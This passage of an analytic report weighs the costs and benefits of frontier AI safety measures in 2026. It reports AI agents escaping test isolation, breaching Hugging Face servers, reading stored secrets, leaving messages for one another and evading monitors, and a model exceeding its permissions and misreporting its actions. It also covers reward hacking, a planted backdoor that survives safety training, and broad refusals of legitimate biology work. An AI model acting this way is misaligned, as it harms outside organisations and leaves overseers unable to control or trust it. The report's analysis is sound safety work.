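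Safety testing becomes more expensive as models improve, because old tests stop being informative. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company then built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts try the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. This work takes time, and the developer may have to repeat it whenever it changes the model or its safeguards. The developer loses the most when it has to hold a model back because an evaluation found a problem.

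Protecting model weights from theft also costs money and can slow the developer's researchers. The developer has to limit which employees and programs can reach the weights, check the computers that hold them and restrict how much data can leave the building.

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that adding stronger isolation between programs, tighter control of internet access and continuous security testing to its research environments had required substantial engineering and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not give a figure for the cost. A significant number of projects involving Astra were still paused at the time, waiting to move to the new environments. The measures were mainly meant to contain models rather than prevent theft, but both aims require strong barriers around the same computers.

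### Restricted access to capabilities

A developer can also release a model but keep some of its capabilities from most customers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it redirected almost all biology queries to a less capable model. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that dangerous and useful requests are often hard to tell apart. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

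The average customer lost little, because the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. But customers in the affected fields lost almost everything that made the new model better than the old one, and an average over all users would miss most of that loss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of the model, reports that the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another company, Artificial Analysis, found that Fable 5 handed over about 8% of the tasks in the company's general index, mostly science questions.

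In August 2026 Anthropic updated the biology classifier and cut these handovers by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting rules, consulting experts and retraining, so reducing the performance loss added to development costs. Fable 5 still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it is unusable for professional drug development.

Anthropic applies a narrower cybersecurity restriction to two other models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, they may pass a request to an older model if the request involves writing attack code, scanning compiled programs for flaws or testing a system by breaking into it. Customers can still use the newer models to write secure code and look for flaws in source code.

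GPT-6 Astra shows how the cost grows with capability. OpenAI concluded that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore limited the advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers at first and planned to give defenders wider access later. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

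OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. They can slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but for businesses that use Astra through the API, the task stops. A company that runs an automated service on Astra may find that worse than a slightly higher price.

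### Delays and a shelved release in 2026

In 2026, delays were the largest burden that safety measures placed on developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

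OpenAI had separately announced on 7 August that it would slow the development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's preparedness framework required the slowdown, and describes it as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks. By 1 September OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient for release.

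Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations. Earlier that month it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its latest risk report were followed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI might have different release schedules while both prepared to go public. A developer in that position has to consider how investors will react if its competitor releases first.

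OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training got around its internet restrictions on the 20th. It stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, so the training pause lasted at most eleven days. The company used the time to rebuild its training environments without internet access and have its strongest models try to break out of them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this testing as a high-compute exercise, so the pause used computing power as well as time.

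The most expensive case may be OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

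Jain also said the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its permissions. This resembles the conflict at wide angles in Young's theory, where training that improves one quality damages the other. But nobody has published measurements of the relevant directions inside GPT-6.1 Astra, and better training might have improved both qualities.

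None of these cases includes a cost figure, but invented figures show why a delay can cost more than years of extra compute. If a developer spends $1 billion a year running its models, a classifier with a 1% overhead costs it $10 million a year. A four-week delay to a new model that would add $20 million a week to profits costs $80 million, as much as eight years of the classifier. The developer might recover some of this by selling the model for longer, but probably not much if it replaces its models every few months.

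OpenAI's delays were still short. It restarted its largest run about six weeks after the July incident, and GPT-6 Astra reached customers in September. This suggests that a leading developer can withstand a pause of a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about a delay of six months, or about a smaller company whose investors are waiting for its first successful model.

### Confining the cost to dangerous tasks

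There are two reasons to doubt that safety is too expensive to survive competition. Cunningham and colleagues' results show that overheads can fall quickly once engineers work on them. Also, the claim usually assumes that the developer pays for safety on every task, but most tasks are harmless. A request to tidy a spreadsheet needs no special treatment, whereas an AI agent about to change the code of a power grid might deserve a check by several other models and a human expert.

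The overhead for the whole system then depends on three numbers. Let s be the cost of screening every task, as a share of normal compute. Let f be the share of normal compute that goes to the flagged tasks, and k the number of times more expensive those tasks become. The blended overhead is:

s + f × (k − 1)

Suppose a developer handles a million tasks a day at 10 cents each, or $100,000 in total. Screening adds 1%, or $1,000. The screen flags 1,000 tasks for further treatment, which raises the cost of each from 10 cents to $5 and adds $4,900. The total overhead is $5,900, or 5.9%. Giving every task the same treatment would raise the daily bill from $100,000 to $5 million.

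The overhead depends heavily on how well the screen works. If it has to flag 10,000 tasks to catch the same dangerous ones, the extra treatment costs $49,000 and the overhead rises to 50%. The overhead also rises if the dangerous tasks are unusually long. Suppose the 1,000 flagged tasks are run by agents that work for hours, and normally cost $2 each. Treating them at 50 times their normal cost adds $98,000 a day, which nearly doubles the bill, though they are still only one task in a thousand.

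Anthropic's classifiers are a real example of confined costs. In one version, a cheap classifier screened every exchange at about a third of the cost of the expensive classifier behind it. If the expensive check costs 1 unit, screening costs 0.33 units per exchange, and rechecking a tenth of exchanges adds an average of 0.10. More than three-quarters of the 0.43 total is spent screening harmless traffic. A probe used for the first check instead reduced the cost of screening to almost nothing and passed 5.5% of exchanges to the expensive classifier, for a total of about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the previous cost. This matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

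This approach does not always make safety cheap. OpenAI's monitoring also starts with simple detectors and uses expensive investigators only for suspicious cases, yet the overhead is still about 20%. An agent's long series of actions may give the detectors more to flag, and each investigation may take longer than checking a single answer.

Leike makes a related argument about AI systems that do safety research. Suppose this research would normally cost 1% as much as developing a new model. If making the systems trustworthy raises that cost by 1,000%, the total is still only 11%. Customers aren't comparing these systems with a competitor's, so the developer can tolerate a cost that would ruin a commercial product. But the argument holds only if the cost does not compound from one generation of models to the next.

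Restricting access similarly limits how many customers a delay affects. Anthropic estimated that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. It instead blocked the model's use for biology and released it to other customers immediately, so the burden fell mostly on biologists. OpenAI did much the same with Astra's cybersecurity features.

A developer can do this only when the danger is confined to a subject it can block. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its permissions could appear in any task it carried out on its own, from booking travel to editing code. OpenAI had designed it to work with little supervision, so blocking such tasks would have removed much of the reason to release it.

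## Which frontier AI safety measures pay for themselves

Some safety measures make a model easier to sell as well as safer. A developer has commercial reasons to train its model to follow instructions, to stop it from cheating on programming tasks and to protect its weights from theft. Developers adopted most of these measures before any law required a safety framework, so their benefits can't be credited to required plans. Developers have much less to gain from other measures, such as training a model to refuse to help with weapons, which mainly protect people who aren't customers.

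### Training on human preferences

The best-documented case is InstructGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which doesn't teach it to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this in GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

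The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should come only from text the user supplied.

The final training run for the largest InstructGPT took about 1.6% as much compute as training GPT-3. Even 20%, the top of Leike's range for the whole development cost, is low for a change that people preferred to a hundredfold increase in model size.

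InstructGPT did less for outsiders. Most of the requests used in training came from OpenAI's customers, so the model was trained to do what customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues found that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. They acknowledge that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse.

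### Reward hacking, security and monitoring

Reward hacking costs customers money. If a coding model edits a failing test instead of fixing the bug, the customer gets a program that looks finished but breaks in use. The customer's loss is not external harm under the definition used here, but reward hacking can also harm outsiders if an agent breaks into someone else's computer because that is the easiest way to get a high score.

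Developers therefore have a strong reason to reduce reward hacking, although they have not eliminated it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Commercial pressure discourages only the cheating that customers notice. A customer who checks only whether the tests pass may even prefer a model that is good at cheating.

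Security protects the developer's investment. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of an expensive training run without paying for it, and may learn trade secrets. Good security also benefits outsiders. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals and turn off any separate monitoring, and that the developer can no longer fix weaknesses in that copy. The report describes open-weight models, but the same would be true of a stolen model.

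The developer's interest in security is still narrower than the public's. A model loses much of its commercial value when a better one comes out, but it may still help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. A terrorist group that steals a model won't compete for the developer's customers, so the theft may cost the developer little in sales. A company that guards its weights only as trade secrets will probably spend too little on protecting old models and on stopping thieves with no commercial motive.

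Monitoring can help a developer find faults in its own training and protect its research from false results. When Anthropic had a model check about 1,600 records of AI agents doing alignment research, the model found attempts to cheat in 39. Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal calculations represent, also has practical uses. Anthropic made its classifiers much cheaper by using probes that read those calculations directly.

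Existing checks still miss a lot. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It found no single root cause, but the biased reasoning it had identified in its models had become less common in later ones. It suspects that changes to the training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, caused the decline. If so, a developer that examined its environments earlier might have got a more reliable model sooner.

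### Automated alignment research

AI agents may now be able to find some fixes cheaply. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes an experiment, published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one problem at a time, using small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and shared its score with the others. They continued for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

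The score is the share of the gap to perfection that a method closes. If a model behaves honestly on 40% of test questions and training raises this to 85%, the method has closed 45 of the missing 60 points, or 75%. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For deception, they averaged 85%, while methods from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The agents' best methods also improved results on unseen tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

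The comparison with people favors the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the human researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The difference in cost is clearer. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day, excluding the cost of the computers that train the models.

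Anthropic also tried the approach on a much larger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. It gave this model to the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, which closed 65% of the safety gap within 60 hours, not far below the 72% closed in the version Anthropic released. The best method used just over 2,000 training examples.

These results apply to problems that people already know how to measure. The agents had benchmarks as targets, but no benchmarks exist for rare or new kinds of misbehaviour. The three capability tests may have missed damage to other skills, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training.

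Even so, cheaper research lowers Cp, the planning cost in Coglianese and Lazer's model, so more searches are worthwhile for developers even when no law requires them. Fixes that leave capability intact also raise the expected payoff from searching. Anthropic has published the software, so other developers can run the same search without building the tools themselves.

### Sorting the measures

The table applies the three conditions for a win-win discovery. Some entries are judgements, because developers rarely publish what a safety measure earns them.

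| Measure | Reduces external harm? | Leaves the developer better off? | Would developers miss it without a required plan? | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training on human preferences** | Partly | Yes | No | A |
| **Reducing reward hacking** | Yes | Yes, where customers notice | No | A |
| **Protecting model weights** | Yes | Yes, up to the value of the secrets | No | A, up to that value |
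| **Monitoring models** | Yes | Sometimes | No | A where it pays |
| **Automated alignment research** | Yes, for known problems | Probably | Not at Anthropic | A |
| **Auditing training environments for faults** | Yes | Probably | Possibly | B |
| **Safeguards against weapons misuse** | Yes | Seldom | No | C or D |

Most of the measures that pay for themselves belong in scenario A, where the firm plans and acts without a law. OpenAI trained InstructGPT almost four years before California's law took effect. Anthropic ran its automated research after the law took effect, but the law's main duties don't require developers to look for new training methods.

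The most plausible candidate for scenario B is a systematic audit of training environments. A developer may have many environments and not know in advance which ones teach a model bad habits, so the search could look too expensive for an uncertain result. But a developer that finds a faulty environment has good reason to repair it, because the fault wastes compute and makes the model less reliable. Factories similarly overlooked solvent costs until they had to trace them. The evidence is thin, since Anthropic offers the link between its environments and the improvement only as a hypothesis.

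Automated alignment research could also be a scenario B discovery for a developer that has never tried it. But the agents' time costs around $1,000, so the planning cost could hardly explain why the developer hasn't looked. The developer would have to be underestimating what it might find, like the misjudging firms in the earlier example.

### Whether safety improves with capability

If more capable models were automatically safer, developers would improve safety simply by competing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested dozens of models to see whether the more capable ones were safer. They combined each model's results on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models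 differ most. The score captured about 71% of the variation among models trained for conversation.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

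| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **ETHICS** | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| **TruthfulQA** | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| **MT-Bench** | It gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| **Discrim-Eval** | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| **Human-written jailbreaks** | It resists attempts to get around its safety training | −31.4% |
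| **Sycophancy** | It doesn't repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| **WMDP, biology section** | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues warn that developers can present a larger model's higher scores on these benchmarks as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. Developers will probably improve these scores even without a planning mandate, so a framework full of such measures would look impressive but change little about what developers do.

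WMDP, a test of weapons knowledge, counts every correct answer about dangerous biology against the model, so a more knowledgeable model almost has to score worse. The correlation shows that general training brings dangerous knowledge with it, but a capable model won't necessarily share that knowledge, because its developer can train it to refuse or add a classifier.

Later studies are also mixed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are correct) from honesty (whether its statements match those beliefs under pressure to lie). Among 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest, with a correlation of −59.9% between compute and honesty. This distinction helps explain the high figure for TruthfulQA, which mostly measures accuracy.

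*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) suggests that the relationship between reasoning and truthfulness can change direction as models grow. In one family of eight models with up to 12 billion parameters, models that reasoned better scored lower on TruthfulQA, but among larger models from several families, they scored higher. This is encouraging for accuracy, but it doesn't resolve the problem of models lying under pressure.

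The developer's choices may matter more for safety than the model's capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models' knowledge and whether they resorted to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). When the researchers expanded the group to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16, which could easily be due to chance. Models with similar knowledge differed in safety depending on which company had made them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared larger and smaller models under pressure to meet a performance target, and found that larger models behaved worse in one family and better in another.

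Newer models show much the same pattern. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models apply human rights to people's everyday lives and scores them on both capability and avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm.

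Another way to study the question is to measure how much work it takes to make models of different sizes equally safe. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, writes this as

B = aN^α

where B is the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target, N is the model's size or capability, a is a constant, and α determines how fast the effort grows. If α is below 1, safety takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in line with N. Using published data on small text classifiers, Canale estimated α at 0.60 for defence against adversarial attacks. A model ten times larger would then need only about four times as much defensive training. If α were 1.2, it would need almost 16 times as much.

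In Canale's tests on open models with up to 72 billion parameters, correcting false answers took slightly less effort as the models grew. The result for sycophancy was too uncertain to classify. A hidden behaviour planted in the models was easy to remove when the trainer knew what triggered it, but it survived ordinary safety training at four of the five model sizes. Canale makes no claim about frontier models, so these results are best treated as a reason to expect that whether a safety measure pays for itself will depend on the risk it addresses.

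Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who researches alignment, takes a more optimistic view in Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thinks models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, including at following their developers' written specifications. He is also encouraged that models show little sign of scheming together, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. But he thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and lists dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to attack among the unsolved problems. His graphs illustrate his intuitions and contain no data. His view is compatible with the benchmark results if developers' safety work, rather than capability itself, produced most of the improvement.

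### Whether customers reward safer models

Customers could make more safety measures profitable by paying extra for safe models or refusing to buy unsafe ones. Available measurements suggest they reward capability much more. On the public website LMArena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.621 between these votes and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose unsafe actions when working as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between the votes and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most popular models and among the most likely to act unsafely.

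A business choosing a supplier, such as a bank, may care more than LMArena's voters do about an agent that exceeds its permissions, but it also needs a reliable way to tell which model is safer. Wang and colleagues found that popular safety benchmarks rank the same models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first of 18 on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and last on a test of whether models recognise harmless behaviour as harmless. The first test counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. On another measure, a program that answered "unsafe" to every question would have beaten five of 21 models.

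Insurers and auditors face the same difficulty. An insurer can offer a safer developer a lower premium only if it can measure the difference in risk, and catastrophes are too rare to provide much data. Even in Massachusetts, where the hazards were familiar, toxics use reduction hardly changed factories' insurance premiums. An auditor who confirms that a developer followed its own framework gives customers some assurance but doesn't tell them whether a competitor's model is safer.

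Customers may also prefer a less aligned product because it works better. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. A business that sees the solution but not how the agents reached it will probably buy the multi-agent product.

### Measures that mainly protect outsiders

Safeguards against weapons misuse benefit the developer least. A classifier that stops someone from learning how to spread a pathogen protects people who may never have heard of the developer. Customers gain nothing from it, and it may block answers that those who work in biology need.

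These safeguards do not come automatically with greater capability either. AISI found that models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money the company puts into them. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of biological misuse requests in one leading model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

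AISI also found that simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models and that safeguards were usually much weaker outside biology. One would expect such unevenness if each developer decides for itself how much to spend on protecting strangers.

Some developers spend heavily on these safeguards. They may worry about lawsuits, bad publicity or stricter laws, or their staff may want to prevent a disaster. Those are good reasons, but none is a saving that developers could discover through planning, and they already know the safeguards exist.

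### Why the fear of ruin is not enough

A developer might still pay for these safeguards because a catastrophe would ruin it too. But it can lose no more than it is worth, so this incentive doesn't reflect the full harm a catastrophe could do to others. Its safeguards also can't stop a competitor's model from causing a catastrophe that ruins the whole industry.

Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers are each worth $100 billion. A catastrophe caused by any of their models would bankrupt all five and cost outsiders $2 trillion. Each developer can spend $400 million a year on a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

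| Whose losses count | Loss in a catastrophe | Yearly value of one safeguard | Worth $400 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The developer that pays** | $100 billion | $100 million | No |
| **All five developers** | $500 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| **Outsiders** | $2 trillion | $2 billion | Yes |

A developer acting alone would spend $400 million to protect $100 million of its own expected value, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. If all five developers bought it, each would spend $400 million and gain $500 million in protection. But each would do better still if only the other four bought it, because dropping its own safeguard would save $400 million and lose only $100 million in protection. Without an agreement or a law, then, none of the five buys the safeguard.

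Requiring all five to install the safeguard would therefore leave each $100 million a year better off. That gain would not come from a discovery, because they already knew about the safeguard. Requiring them only to write a plan would not help, since each would still prefer to leave the safeguard out.

The incentive is even weaker if attackers can switch models. If half of the attackers whom one developer turns away succeed with a competitor's model, the safeguard lowers the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, and the developer's own benefit falls to $50 million a year.

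Fear of ruin does justify cheaper measures. A classifier that cost $10 million a year and lowered the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points would be worth buying even for a developer acting alone. The $400 million safeguard would be too, if the developer were worth more than $400 billion. Larger developers therefore have more reason to protect the public than smaller ones, provided they estimate the risk correctly.

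The argument is also weaker for smaller disasters. An attack that caused just over $1 billion in property damage could meet California's definition of a catastrophe, but it would not bankrupt a company worth $100 billion. The company's loss would depend largely on whether it had to pay compensation, and investigators might never trace the attack to its model.

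## Whether a required plan would reveal anything developers have overlooked

A planning requirement can help firms find measures that both reduce harm and save money only if they have overlooked such measures. Frontier developers seem less likely than Massachusetts factories to have overlooked any, because they employ safety teams and began writing safety plans before any law required them. Yet in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both missed cheap precautions and lost weeks of work to the resulting incidents. Their existing plans did not prevent this, so it is uncertain how much a required plan would add.

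### Why there may be little left to find

The argument that developers have overlooked little has four premises:

1. Wasted chemicals show up as a cost once somebody counts them, while most AI risk appears in no account.
2. Factories gave toxic chemicals little attention, while frontier developers have safety teams and wrote frameworks before the law.
3. AI engineers track compute closely, so they have already made the cheap savings.
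4. There are few frontier developers, so there will be few searches, and ideas will spread slowly.

TURA's costing rule worked because factories were already paying the hidden costs of a chemical and only had to trace them. A developer that traces the costs of a model will find compute and salaries, but no entry for the chance that the model helps someone make a pathogen. This is a strong objection where the harm falls on outsiders, but some dangerous behaviour also wastes the developer's own money. After its agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The agents kept trying anyway. Some had already obtained the answer by cheating, but went on attacking for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain. Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than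 impossible, but a simple count of unsolved tasks would have shown OpenAI where its agents were likely to waste compute.

Good evidence also supports the premise about attention. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two years before California passed its law. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, analyzes sabotage by the company's own models before any other threat. However, a company can take a danger seriously and still fail to check every place where it could arise. In April 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Limited attention, which economists use to explain why factories miss savings,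 can therefore affect even a developer that is trying hard.

Engineers look for ways to save compute. Anthropic's engineers cut the overhead of its classifiers from about 24% to about 1%, though no law required it. But developers also compete on speed, and working quickly creates waste that they don't have time to remove. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%, including broken tasks and tasks on which a model could cheat. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of reward hacking.

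Many searches find nothing, so the small number of AI developers matters. In the earlier hypothetical example, each firm had a 10% chance of finding a valuable change. At that rate, the 645 factories that reported under TURA in 1993 would make about 64 discoveries, while five AI developers would together have only a 41% chance of making at least one. Massachusetts planners who worked for several companies could also carry ideas from one to another, whereas AI developers guard their research, though warnings do spread quickly among them. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, Anthropic began checking its own evaluations on 23 July and by 24 July had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. One developer's search can also cover far more activity than one factory's.

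### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how a test of its models' hacking ability turned into a real attack. The company had tried to isolate the test from the internet, but the agents got out and looked for answers on other companies' systems. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

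OpenAI already had safeguards that could have made the attack less likely, but it had not applied them to the test. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in order to measure what the models could do without them. That was not a reason to leave out monitors that read a model's reasoning and alert staff. OpenAI was running such monitors on many of its large training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors it had at the time might have done worse, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the breach to get better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

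The instructions also mattered. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses in its products, the models' tendency to attack other systems fell more than 100-fold in some experiments, which OpenAI's technical report describes as preliminary. If the result holds, a few paragraphs of instructions would have removed much of the danger.

Staff had also seen warning signs. The behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The incident response leaders did not learn how significant the messages were. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events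 of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their investigation therefore did not cover the decisions staff made in May and June.

OpenAI lost more than the time it spent on the training pause. It stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack and of the models derived from it. The research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had to move staff to security work and rebuild parts of its research infrastructure. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and other state attorneys general told it to preserve documents.

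### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The lapse at Anthropic was simpler. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into the computers of a fictional company. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that had built the tests. Three models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

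Checking the connection before the tests began could have prevented this. Anthropic now asks its partners to do that before every cyber evaluation. The partners should also tell the model which systems it may attack, confirm that the task has a solution and monitor the model as it works. Apart from the monitoring, these steps mostly take staff time.

Anthropic first suggested that a clearer prompt would probably have kept its models off the internet, but its later investigation makes that fix look less reliable. When researchers reran parts of the worst incident with stronger signs that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. One of the company's new monitors would also have missed this incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would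 have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Checking the connection would therefore have prevented these incidents, although it would not have corrected the models' behaviour.

The first search was quick but missed an incident from January. Anthropic discovered this fourth incident in August, while gathering records for an outside review by METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, but found no others as serious.

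Besides pausing its evaluations, Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to records and staff for at least eight weeks. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had not fully answered most of his questions. He also pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic had started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

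### A gap that cost Anthropic little

Another lapse lasted longer but did the company less damage. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and that many of the firms that hired them screened them inadequately. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations.

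A model that Anthropic used to search the 133 million exchanges flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and staff who read those 62 found no clear misuse. Correcting the setting presumably cost little, but the gap had cost Anthropic almost nothing, so closing it saved almost nothing. The correction mainly protected people outside the company. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that it had "other, similar issues unknown to us".

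### Other developers

Developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic also had problems of this kind. Axios reports that Meta's models broke into real systems during testing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The report documented dozens of incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents may have been less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but they suggest that the weaknesses were common to the industry.

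### Whether planning would have found the fixes

Most of the 2026 fixes extended a familiar precaution to somewhere the developer had not been using it. The table gives a judgement on whether a careful plan written beforehand would have identified each fix.

| Lapse | Fix | Likely expense | Would planning have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI did not monitor its cyber evaluations** | Run the existing monitors on them | Roughly 20% of the compute monitored | Probably, by listing where models run and which safeguards apply there |
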